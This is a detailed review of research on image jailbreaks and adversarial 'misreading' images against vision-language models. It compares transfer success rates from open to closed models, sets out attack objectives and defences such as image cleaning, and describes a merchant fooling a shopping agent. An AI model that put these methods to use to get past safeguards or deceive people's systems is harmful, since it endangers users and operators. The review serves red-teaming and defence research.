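*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found that jailbreak images almost never worked on models other than those used to make them. Newer attacks do transfer between open models. Four teams have reported success rates between 16% and 69% on closed models. Of these, only *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often the closed models answered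 the same requests without an attack. Its image made three small closed models somewhat more likely to answer but had no clear effect on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### More than 40 open models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested jailbreak images only on open vision-language models. They used more than 40, including 18 new ones that they released. In each attack, a program adjusted one image until the attacked model was likely to answer many different harmful requests. They treated every model not used to make an image as an outside target for it. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

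The team attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was made for, whether or not the underlying language model had safety training, but none worked on any other model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. The team also prepared images on eight models at once, using three different groups of eight. Each image worked on all the models in its group but on none outside it.

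These results contrast sharply with those of Zou and colleagues, whose text suffixes had worked on closed models a year earlier. But Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". They thought a different search might have given different results, but lacked the computing power to try more elaborate ones.

### Transfer between close relatives

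The team then tested transfer where it should be easy, between four models that began with identical weights and differed only in how much extra data each was trained on. An image prepared on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the model used to prepare the image was about 87.5%.

An image prepared on a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model once it had been trained for three passes. The score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack.

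A small difference in training blocked transfer. Some developers, such as the Qwen Team, first train only the part between the encoder and the language model. A jailbreak image made on a model trained without this stage had no effect on a model trained with it, even though both started from the same weights.

Finally, the team collected nine models that differed only in a few details of training. They prepared images on eight and tested them on the ninth. The score nearly reached its maximum for every target except the one with the separate first stage, which still resisted the images.

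Few outsiders could meet these conditions against a closed model. Even an open and a closed model from the same family, such as Alibaba's Qwen4, may differ too much, because two extra passes through the same data removed most of the effect in these tests. A hosted model only lightly retrained from published weights, or a product fine-tuned from them, would be a better match.

### UltraBreak and the newer open models

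Cui and colleagues designed a different search, called UltraBreak. They used it to make one image on one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested the image on five other open models with three standard sets of harmful requests. The table compares UltraBreak's average success rate on those five models with that of UMK, an older gradient attack.

| Set of requests | No attack | UMK | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
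| SafeBench | 40.6% | 20.0% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench | 6.0% | 5.2% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35.1% | 21.8% | 58.5% |

The results in the UMK column match the 2024 findings. On SafeBench, UMK succeeded 97.8% of the time on the model it was prepared on, but its success rate on the other models was lower than with no attack.

UltraBreak clearly transfers, and only some of its success comes from the wording that accompanies the image. On SafeBench, the wording alone had an average success rate of 40.8% on four of the open models, and adding the image raised it to 71.8%.

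The results on closed models are much weaker:

| Closed model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

Nearly all the unrounded rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 requests per model. If so, the difference for GPT-5 is one extra answer. For two rates p and q, each measured on n requests, the usual margin of error on the difference is:

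> margin = 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ]

With rates of 26% and 24% and 50 requests, the margin of error is about 17 points either way. The test found no effect on GPT-5, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. For the three small models combined, the gain is about 12 points with a margin of about 10, so it is probably real.

Cui and colleagues say plainly that UltraBreak's transfer to the two larger models is limited.

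### Higher rates from three other attacks

Three other papers report results on closed models. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) used an image that was prepared on Qwen-VL, an early open model from Alibaba, and was meant to work with any request. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a separate image for each request, made with only the public CLIP encoder. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used images prepared on Qwen3-VL-8B, in tests run between September 16 and October 20, 2026.

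| Attack | Closed model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Seeing No Evil* | GPT-4o | 17.0% |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.6% |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% |
| Text-anchored attack | GPT-4o | 52.3% |
| Text-anchored attack | Gemini (version not stated) | 68.9% |
| Text-anchored attack | Baidu's ERNIE | 35.7% |
| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | GPT-5.6 | 41.9% |
| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1% |

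*Seeing No Evil* gives figures of 52.0% for GPT-4o, 39.6% for Claude and 54.8% for Gemini in its main text, but the appendix it cites has the lower numbers shown in the table above. The appendix averages are safer to use because they agree with the individual results listed beside them. The paper's limitations section describes the method as white-box and leaves black-box attacks to future work.

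The text-anchored attack's 52.3% is its rate on GPT-4o and also, by coincidence, its average over the three systems.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* matters most for a release decision today because the models it attacks are recent. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-6 to judge the answers but did not report attacking it, and they did not test any Claude model.

Leaving out the legal, financial and health topics hardly changes Zhang and colleagues' average success rates, which fall from 41.9% to 40.4% on GPT-5.6 and from 47.1% to 46.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cui and colleagues had dropped these topics from SafeBench because answering such requests may do little harm. Financial advice (59.8%) and legal opinions (56.1%) had two of the highest success rates on GPT-5.6, but the attack also succeeded on 44.5% of malware requests and 20.6% of requests about illegal activity.

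More seriously, these images may not depend only on the open model's gradients, because the method can also train two small helper models on a target's past answers. One predicts whether the target will refuse, and the other whether its answer will be harmful. With both helpers, images prepared on Qwen3-VL succeeded 70.0% of the time on InternVL3.5, another open model. Removing one helper lowered the rate to 54.9%, and removing the other instead lowered it to 39.3%.

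If the tests on GPT-5.6 used helper models trained on GPT-5.6's answers, part of the 41.9% came from querying the closed model. Withholding an open model's weights would not prevent those queries.

### What the success rates leave out

None of these three papers reports how often its closed targets answered the same requests without an attack. That rate could be low or high. In Cui and colleagues' tests, open models answered 35.1% of MM-SafetyBench requests with no attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, three other open models answered only 5% to 6% of requests from MM-SafetyBench and AdvBench sent as plain text. The attack on GPT-5.6 added about 37 points if the model would have answered 5% of the requests anyway, but about 7 points if it would have answered 35%.

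Beating an older attack doesn't show that a new jailbreak image works better than no image, because the older attack may do worse than no attack. *Seeing No Evil* compares its image with one made by an earlier method from Qi and colleagues, which scored between 5.9% and 11.6% on the same closed models. When Cui and colleagues tried that method on small closed models, it succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% for no attack. A strange picture can apparently distract a model from the request. In one example from Li, Ren and Zhu, Qwen-VL responded to a harmful request by describing a panda.

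Li, Ren and Zhu's image lost most of its effect after ordinary processing, which is another reason to doubt that it did much on the closed models. On Qwen-VL, the model it was made for, its success rate fell from 92% to 6% after light JPEG compression, and to 10% after the image was shrunk slightly and enlarged again. An effect that fragile seems unlikely to survive on a different company's model, so some of the harmful answers may have had little to do with the altered pixels. Zhang and colleagues report that their own images remain effective after compression, resizing and cropping.

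#### Pictures that already show the harmful subject

For AdvBench and similar collections of text, Li, Cao and colleagues began with a picture that an image generator had made from the harmful request. The picture may therefore help an attacker before any program alters it. They checked this on MiniGPT-4, an old open model:

| Image | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting picture, unaltered | 45.0% |
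| Starting picture with random noise | 46.0% |
| Picture altered by simply matching CLIP's features | 18.2% |
| Picture altered by the full attack | 60.0% |

The picture already worked 45% of the time before the full attack, which raised its success rate by 15 percentage points. A simpler use of the same encoder's gradients made the picture much less effective. There is no such comparison for GPT-4o or Gemini, so it is unknown how much of the 52.3% and 68.9% success rates came from the gradients.

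Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, show how to run these comparisons properly. They studied images designed without gradients and kept the harmful instruction identical in every condition. As controls, they sent the instruction alone and with an unrelated harmless picture. Most models seldom complied in either case, but did so much more often when the attack images were attached.

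Pairing each request with a scene generated for a different request lowered the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by about 12 points, which suggests that the subject of the picture matters for that model. The other models showed no detectable effect or gave results that were hard to interpret.

Small details can matter. Two versions of one attack that differed only in padding and borders were 19 points apart on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, although the team tested each version only once per request.

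#### Judges, requests and samples

All of these studies use a program to decide whether an answer is harmful, and the programs disagree. Li, Cao and colleagues measured their attack's success rate as 77% by majority vote of five people, 68% with the language model DeepSeek as judge, and 65% with Qwen3. Chen and colleagues treat differences of about 10 points as within the range of disagreement between judges.

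Cruder ways of measuring an attack's success are less accurate. A common one counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When Li, Cao and colleagues applied it to a hand-made attack on the open model InstructBLIP, they got a success rate of 68.5%. The rate was 30.5% when they used GPT-4 to check whether the answers gave actual harmful help.

The choice of requests can affect the measured success rate even more than the choice of judge. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the image from *Seeing No Evil* succeeded with 58.7% of the requests in HarmBench and 11.4% of those in JailbreakBench, both standard sets. An average of the two is a poor guide to an attacker's chance of success with a particular request.

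Some samples are also small. Li, Cao and colleagues base their main comparisons on 40 requests, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way.

The attacks also differ in difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and Li, Ren and Zhu all tried to make one image that would work with any request, which is harder than making an image for a single request. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds on InternVL3.5. Images made on Qwen3-VL for particular requests succeeded 70.0% of the time, while a single universal image worked on an average of 22 out of 40 new requests (55%). A misuser with one goal needs only the easier kind, so the 2024 results may understate what such a person can do.

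The target's age does not fully explain how well these attacks work. UltraBreak did better on small closed models than on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that could be due to size rather than age. The reported success rate on GPT-5.6 is more than twice the rate *Seeing No Evil* found on GPT-4o, an older model.

### Why the images transfer poorly

#### Too many possible images

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the search too much freedom. A text attack of the kind Zou and colleagues used picks about 20 tokens from a vocabulary of up to 160,000. A 512-by-512 image has 786,432 values, each with 256 possible settings:

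> possible suffixes = 160,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴
>
> possible images = 256^786,432 ≈ 10^1,900,000

There are so many possible images that a program can nearly always find one that exploits quirks of the particular models it attacks, without having to find a weakness that all models share. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, and why the resulting image still failed on a ninth.

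Cui and colleagues' results partly support this idea. When they removed UltraBreak's limits on what the image could look like, its success rate on the attacked model rose from 81.6% to 89.8%, but its average on four other models fell from 71.8% to 52.0%. With the limits in place, the images developed shapes resembling letters. Most vision-language models learn to read text in pictures, so such shapes could carry meaning across models.

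But the limits alone were not enough. UltraBreak also rewards answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording, and removing only that reward gave an average of 55.8% on the other models.

#### Attacks on a model's internal numbers

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta et al., 2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing that input. It argues that input attacks can transfer because every model receives the same kind of input, while attacks on internal representations usually can't because each model arranges those numbers differently.

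A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model turns an input x into internal numbers h = Wx and then computes a score v·h. A second model rotates the internal numbers by R and undoes the rotation at the end:

> score of second model = (vR⁻¹)·(RWx) = v·(Wx) = score of first model

The two models give the same score for every input, so any input that fools one also fools the other. If the attacker instead adds a change d directly to the internal numbers, the first score rises by v·d and the second by (vR⁻¹)·d. For example, if v and d are both (1, 0) and R is a quarter turn, the first score rises by 1 and the second doesn't change.

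A jailbreak image optimised for one model's final answer may not transfer to other models, even though it is an input. A written word is the same for every model, but the part that connects the image encoder to the language model lays out visual tokens differently in each one. The image may therefore act more like a change to the original model's internal numbers than like a text prompt.

This fits the finding that training the connecting part in a separate stage blocked transfer even between models that began with the same weights. Schaeffer and colleagues also concluded from that finding that how image features enter the language model is critical.

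If CLIP encodes an altered picture as though it were a different one, any model that can interpret CLIP's output will misidentify the picture in the same way. An image optimised for a harmful answer, however, can depend on everything that happens after the encoder. Images designed to be misidentified may therefore transfer better than jailbreaks. This difference helps to explain why Shayegani and colleagues could attack LLaVA using only CLIP's gradients, while Schaeffer and colleagues found that a shared encoder didn't help jailbreaks transfer.

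#### Similar models and distillation

Angell and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, studied text jailbreaks on open models. They found that jailbreaks transferred better between models that represent harmless prompts similarly. To test whether similarity was the cause, they trained one model on another's answers to harmless prompts, a form of distillation. Jailbreaks then transferred better between the two.

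If the same is true of images, an open model trained on a closed model's answers would be a better surrogate for attacking it. Zou and colleagues suspected that their text attacks transferred to ChatGPT partly because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. A developer that trains on another company's outputs would then have more reason to test whether attacks on its own model also work on that company's. However, if transfer depends on similar internal representations, the effect may not extend to images, because training on another model's text need not make the two models process visual tokens alike.

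#### The size of the open model

Cui and colleagues think their attack failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly because those models are so much larger than the surrogate, the model they prepared it on. They also prepared attacks on Qwen2-VL models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters and tried them on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. The attacks generally transferred better when the surrogate was larger and the target was smaller. They expect still larger surrogates to work on larger targets, but they didn't have the computing power to check.

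Two surrogate sizes from one family are weak evidence for a trend, but if the trend is real, the tests on closed models may understate what attackers can do with the newest open models. All four teams prepared their images on models with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer, while Thinking Machines' open-weight Inkling has 975 billion. No one seems to have published a test of jailbreak images prepared on an open model of that size.

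## Do images that change what a model sees work on closed ones?

An attacker can also use an open model's gradients to alter an image so that a closed model misidentifies what it shows. A person might see a dog while the model describes a plate of food. The attacker doesn't have to overcome a refusal, because they ask for nothing forbidden.

These images work on closed models far more reliably than jailbreak images do. In October 2026, Jia and colleagues reported that, on average, six commercial models described an altered image as a different picture, chosen by the researchers, 75.0% of the time.

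The attacker starts with a source picture x, which people will see, and a target picture t, which the model should see instead. In its simplest form, the search is:

> maximise over d the average of cos( f(x + d), f(t) ) over several public encoders f, with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that an encoder produces for picture x, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. As before, d is the change to the picture and e is the limit on that change. The formula uses no harmful answer and no information about the closed model.

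### Results on eleven commercial models

Jia and colleagues prepared their images on three versions of CLIP, on DINOv2 (an encoder trained only on images) and on InternVL3-1B (a small vision-language model). They tried the same 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures on every model and ran seven older attacks for comparison. The last five rows of the table come from tests in August 2026.

| Closed model | Best older attack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
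|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

On six open models the attack averaged 86.3%, so moving to closed models cost it only about 11 points.

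Many of the jailbreak studies left out a test with no attack, which made their success rates hard to interpret. Jia and colleagues don't report one either, but its absence matters less here because two of the older attacks averaged only 0.1% and 0.6% success on the first six models. A model therefore very rarely matches the target picture by chance, and nearly all of the 75.0% must come from the attack.

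### What counts as a success

The closed model writes one caption for the altered image and another for the target image, each of at most 25 words. GPT-4o then scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success.

This test is fairly loose. The instructions to GPT-4o describe scores between 0.5 and 0.7 as "same subject but different perspectives or missing details". They also call for a high score when one caption merely adds information, so a caption that mentions both the original subject and the target might pass. The test also covers only captions, so it doesn't show whether the model would misread a number, answer a specific question wrongly or act on its mistake.

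The choice of cut-off makes an enormous difference. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced an attack called M-Attack and counted any score above 0.3 as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) later tested M-Attack on the same closed model, GPT-4o, with much stricter cut-offs:

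| Cut-off | M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 22.4% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% |

Newer attacks also rarely reach the strictest cut-off, a score of 0.9. The one in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reached it only 3% to 15% of the time on recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models. That cut-off may be too strict, since two captions of the same unaltered picture won't always score 0.9. But results were also poor when Li and colleagues checked descriptions against keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake". On GPT-4o, only 13% of the altered images produced a description that matched all the keywords. Attackers can control the general subject a model reports much better than they can control the details.

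### How M-Attack aged

In March 2025, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. In Jia and colleagues' 2026 comparison, it scored 28.5% on GPT-5.5.

Jia and colleagues also used a stricter cut-off and different pictures, so their results don't establish that newer models are more resistant to M-Attack. A better comparison comes from some of M-Attack's developers. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the 0.3 cut-off and tried M-Attack on models released up to the autumn of 2026. The table combines their results with the original ones. Each figure comes from 100 pairs of pictures.

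| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | GPT-6 Astra: 40% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 29% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 85% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 78% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 88% |

M-Attack became much less effective on OpenAI's models and much more effective on Anthropic's. The judge changed from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol between the two sets of tests, but that is unlikely to have lowered one company's figures and raised another's. The drop on OpenAI's models seems to have been recent, because M-Attack still succeeded on GPT-5 between 93% and 98% of the time, depending on how long the model reasoned.

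Nobody outside the companies knows why. OpenAI may have changed its encoder, trained on altered images or begun cleaning the images users upload. Anthropic may have adopted an encoder more like CLIP.

Zhao and colleagues then improved the attack, raising success on a larger set of 1,000 pairs from 28% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra and from 26% to 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The improved attack used four versions of CLIP, a design from 2021, so most of the gain probably came from a better search rather than newer open models. The choice of public models still mattered somewhat, because adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B raised success on three GPT-6 models by another 7 to 14 points.

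A developer that tests its model against last year's attack could therefore badly overestimate how resistant the model is. GPT-6 Astra looked fairly resistant to M-Attack, but an improved version of the attack nearly doubled the success rate without access to the model's weights.

Comparisons between attacks are less reliable than they look. Zhao and colleagues' new attack scored 76% on GPT-6 Luna in one test of 100 pairs and 58% in another, apparently with the same settings. Researchers also usually run their rivals' attacks themselves. Wang and colleagues retested more than a hundred attacks on image classifiers under common settings and found that some did no better than established ones, which suggests that earlier comparisons were unfair.

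#### How visible the changes are

The attack is supposed to leave the picture looking normal to people. To test this, Zhao and colleagues showed people 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures and asked them to label each one as altered or unaltered. When each pixel value could change by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps, the usual limit in these studies, people spotted 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. So the changes are often visible to someone looking for them, though a casual viewer would presumably notice fewer.

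With a limit of 8 steps, people spotted 27% of the altered pictures, and the attack still worked 44% to 51% of the time on the GPT-6 models. With a limit of 4 steps, it worked at most 20% of the time.

### Cleaning the image first

A model's operator can process every picture before the model receives it, to try to destroy the attacker's small changes. Jia and colleagues tested six such methods on the first six commercial models in their table, with 100 pairs of pictures per model.

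| Cleaning step | Average success of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Smoothing that keeps sharp edges | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a network that compresses and rebuilds the picture | 61.8% |
| Median filter, which gives each pixel the middle value of its neighbourhood | 60.5% |
| DISCO, another network that rebuilds the picture | 58.7% |

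The best cleaning method stopped fewer than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Before cleaning, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% on the full set of pictures. Jia and colleagues tuned the attack on samples of 100 pairs, which may explain some of the difference, so the drop from cleaning is more informative than the final rates.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a stronger method, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it with an image generator. In tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, the attack still worked between 20% and 72% of the time after a light version, depending on the model. A heavy version cut that to 8% or less, but it comes close to drawing a new picture. For a company that reads invoices, that could be worse than an attack, because the generator might change the figures.

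Neither study measured how much the cleaning harmed the models' answers about ordinary pictures, so an operator can't yet judge whether the protection justifies that harm. The attackers in these tests also didn't try to anticipate the cleaning. Athalye and colleagues' 2018 work on image classifiers suggests that an attacker who included the cleaning step in the search would do better.

### A shopping agent that buys the wrong item

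A wrong caption does little harm on its own. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) tested what happens when a model spends money based on what it sees.

The experiment used 200 simulated shopping pages in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with an expensive item and a cheap one. The user tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest. The attacker is a merchant who can alter only the photograph of the expensive item, while its true price stays on the page in plain text. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks on the expensive item.

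The search altered the photograph in ways that both pushed the encoder's output towards that of typical cheap goods and made the click on the expensive item more likely. Qian and Kang prepared the images on two open models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6.

| Change to the page | Mobile-Agent-v2 (runs on Qwen-VL) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
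| "Best Deal" label added by hand | 32% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Pop-up | 45% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Altered photograph | 82% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

The altered photograph succeeded about twice as often as the pop-up and is much harder for a person to notice. The success rate doubled again when the attacker had the target's weights. Images that Qian and Kang prepared on Qwen-VL alone worked on the closed models only 9% to 13% of the time.

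Qian and Kang also read the agents' explanations for some of the successful attacks. In 45% of those cases, the agent acknowledged the high price and then justified it, for example by calling the item a better-value package. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it matched the price to the wrong item. These explanations are weak evidence about the mechanism because they may not reflect what caused the click.

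The results probably overstate what a merchant could do today. The attacker knew the page's layout in advance, but a real page changes as other sellers come and go. Each test also involved a single click, and the closed models date from 2024.

The best defence was a separate program that checked the price, without using the picture, before the agent could act. It cut the attack's success on Mobile-Agent-v2 from 82% to 12%, but it also lowered the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages from 96% to 88%. The attack still worked 68% of the time when the picture was blurred and 58% of the time against a hardened version of CLIP.

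### Why misreading transfers better than jailbreaking

The results differ greatly. In the only jailbreak study that also tested its closed targets without an attack, the image had no clear effect on the two largest models. Misreading attacks now work more than half the time on most of the closed models that researchers have tried. But no study seems to have prepared both kinds of image on the same open models and tried them on the same closed ones. Some of the difference may come from the looser measure of success, or from how much effort researchers have put into each problem.

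The most likely explanation is that models agree about ordinary pictures and about little else. Suppose that a second encoder g produces the same numbers as the first encoder f, but rotated by R. Rotation doesn't change the angle between two lists, so:

> cos( g(x + d), g(t) ) = cos( R f(x + d), R f(t) ) = cos( f(x + d), f(t) )

If the first encoder maps an altered image close to the target, the second maps it equally close. Both models have learned to describe ordinary pictures, so both describe the target when given the altered image. But a jailbreak image may produce encoder outputs unlike those of any ordinary picture, and nothing in training makes two models respond to such outputs in the same way.

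This argument is conjecture, but parts of it have support. A change made directly to a model's internal numbers can lose its effect on a rotated copy, and Gupta and colleagues calculated how much of the effect typically survives a random rotation. With H internal numbers, the share is:

> √( 2 / (πH) )

For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

They also tested real networks, using ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Pixel changes that made one classifier give a chosen wrong label worked nearly as well on the others, but changes to its internal numbers mostly did not.

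Gupta and colleagues then compared how vision-language models represent the same 100 pictures. Just after the connector, which links the encoder to the language model, no two models had similar representations. By the last layer, the representations were similar again in models built on the same language model. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and connector and directly optimised the numbers entering the language model, the resulting jailbreaks transferred to other models. This is further evidence that the connector blocks transfer, although the tests covered only models with a separate encoder.

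Real encoders also differ by more than a rotation, and the attack weakens as they diverge. Qian and Kang tried their altered photographs on models with other encoders:

| Target's encoder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP | 52% |
| SigLIP | 45% |
| InternViT | 39% |

They call this a preliminary check. The first row also appears to be the white-box result. If so, some of the drop comes from losing access to the target, not from changing the encoder. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. With one of the better search methods, images prepared on ResNet-50 fooled a classifier of a similar type 84.6% of the time, but one with a very different design only 46.3% of the time.

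Refusals probably explain part of the difference too. A jailbreak image has to overcome the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and perhaps a filter as well. An image altered to be misread comes with an ordinary request, which neither the training nor the filter is meant to block. Nobody has measured how much of the difference this explains, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for why jailbreak images transfer so badly.

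### Which harms follow

The best-supported harm is to people who rely on agents that act on pictures from strangers. A merchant, a job applicant or an advertiser could gain from an image that a model misjudges, and the person who loses money may never see anything odd. Longer reasoning offers little protection. OpenAI's o3 sometimes noticed strange marks in Zhao and colleagues' images and zoomed in on them, but its final answer still followed the target picture. The attack succeeded against o3 98% of the time.

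Someone could also alter forbidden pictures to get them past a moderation system that relies on a vision-language model. Zhao and colleagues mention evading safety filters as a risk, but neither they nor Jia and colleagues tested it. Evasion might be easier than the task they tested, because the attacker only needs the model to miss the forbidden content, not to report something specific in its place. It might also be harder, because a moderation system checks for specific content and would flag a picture whose caption mentions the forbidden subject alongside the false one.

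The danger is more doubtful with medical images. Zhao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that GPT-4o described an unrelated everyday scene 97% of the time, but a doctor would spot that mistake immediately. To make a model report a plausible but wrong diagnosis, an attacker would need to control the details of what it describes, which these attacks mostly don't allow.

The same limit applies to the company that reads invoices. An attacker may well be able to make its model describe an invoice as a photograph of a cake. To steal money, though, the attacker would have to make the model read one particular account number in place of another, and none of these tests on closed models shows that this is possible.

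These results also don't show that an attacker can get dangerous knowledge from a closed model. Making a model misread an image can be one step in a jailbreak, as when Shayegani and colleagues made open models see a forbidden subject in a harmless-looking picture. But with a closed model, the attacker would still have to get the harmful answer past the company's refusals and filters.

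## Do gradients give misusers more than hand-made attacks do?

Someone who wants to get past a closed model's refusals can use an open model's gradients to prepare an image, but they can also write a prompt or design an image by hand. Gradient access helps them only if the gradient-based method works more often, costs less or takes less skill than the others.

So far, gradients have rarely given misusers more than hand-made attacks do. For text, hand-written prompts and gradient-free searches work at least as well as gradient attacks. For images, gradients have a large advantage when the attacker has the target model's weights, but that attacker can fine-tune the model instead. Without those weights, writing the harmful request as text in an image works about as well as a strong optimised image. Gradients are more useful to someone who wants to fool another person's system with an image that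 looks normal.

### People and programs against text models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero for attackers. Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of them, using four kinds of attack:

- In the gradient attack, a program used the target's gradients to choose which tokens to change.
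- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed attacks, received a score for each and learned from the scores.
- In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts.
- People attacked the defences by hand in an online contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

The team tested a gradient attack against only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO. It succeeded 96% of the time, and a reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time. The other 11 defences wholly or largely failed against attacks that did not compute the target's gradients.

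Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on text are still unreliable and generally recommend the other three kinds. The gradient method Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 tries about 256,000 inputs to find one short suffix, while the search attack, when it succeeded, typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. The two attacks were tested on different tasks, though, and someone with the weights can try 256,000 inputs on their own computer without anyone noticing.

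The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios with up to 800 queries each. The comparison favours the people because hundreds took part, while the search ran only once per scenario. If 100 people each had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time.

Individual results were much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two more than the search, and the other two people succeeded in fewer than the search.

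None of the 29 scenarios included a gradient attack. They also tested whether an attacker could hide instructions in material that an AI assistant reads, not whether a misuser could get dangerous knowledge out of a model. The contest therefore shows that skilled people can still compete with automated search, but not how either would compare with gradient attacks for a misuser.

Persistence can matter more than the attack method. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, ran automated written attacks on eight open-weight models without using gradients. On average, single messages succeeded 13% of the time and conversations over several turns 64%. The conversation rate ranged from 26% on a small Gemma 3 model to 93% on Mistral Large 2. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells protection against such attacks, and they acknowledge that their automated judge may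 have made mistakes.

### Words drawn in a picture against optimised pixels

Nasr and colleagues point out that, by contrast, simple gradient methods that need little compute broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could. Researchers expected the same methods to work on language models, but found that experts working by trial and error routinely did better.

Vision-language models are vulnerable to both gradient-based and hand-made attacks. Gradient search works well on their pixel inputs, and because they also read words and interpret scenes, a person can put a trick into a picture much as they would into a prompt. An image classifier only returns a label, so a person has far fewer ways to trick it by hand.

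Cui and colleagues, who developed the UltraBreak image attack, tested hand-made and gradient attacks on the same harmful requests. The hand-made attack was FigStep, a published method that presents the request as text in an image. They prepared the two gradient attacks, UMK and UltraBreak, on Qwen2-VL. The last column of the table excludes LLaVA, which answered 80% of the requests without any attack.

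| Attack | Qwen2-VL | Five other open models | The same five without LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 40.6% | 30.6% |
| FigStep (hand-made) | 44.8% | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| UMK (gradients) | 97.8% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| UltraBreak (gradients) | 81.6% | 71.1% | 66.7% |

When attackers had the target's weights, gradient attacks worked about twice as well as hand-made pictures. On the other models, the gradient-based UltraBreak and the hand-made FigStep were close, and which did better depends on whether LLaVA is included. Cui and colleagues present the result as a win for UltraBreak, but much of its lead comes from LLaVA, which hardly needed an attack to comply with harmful requests.

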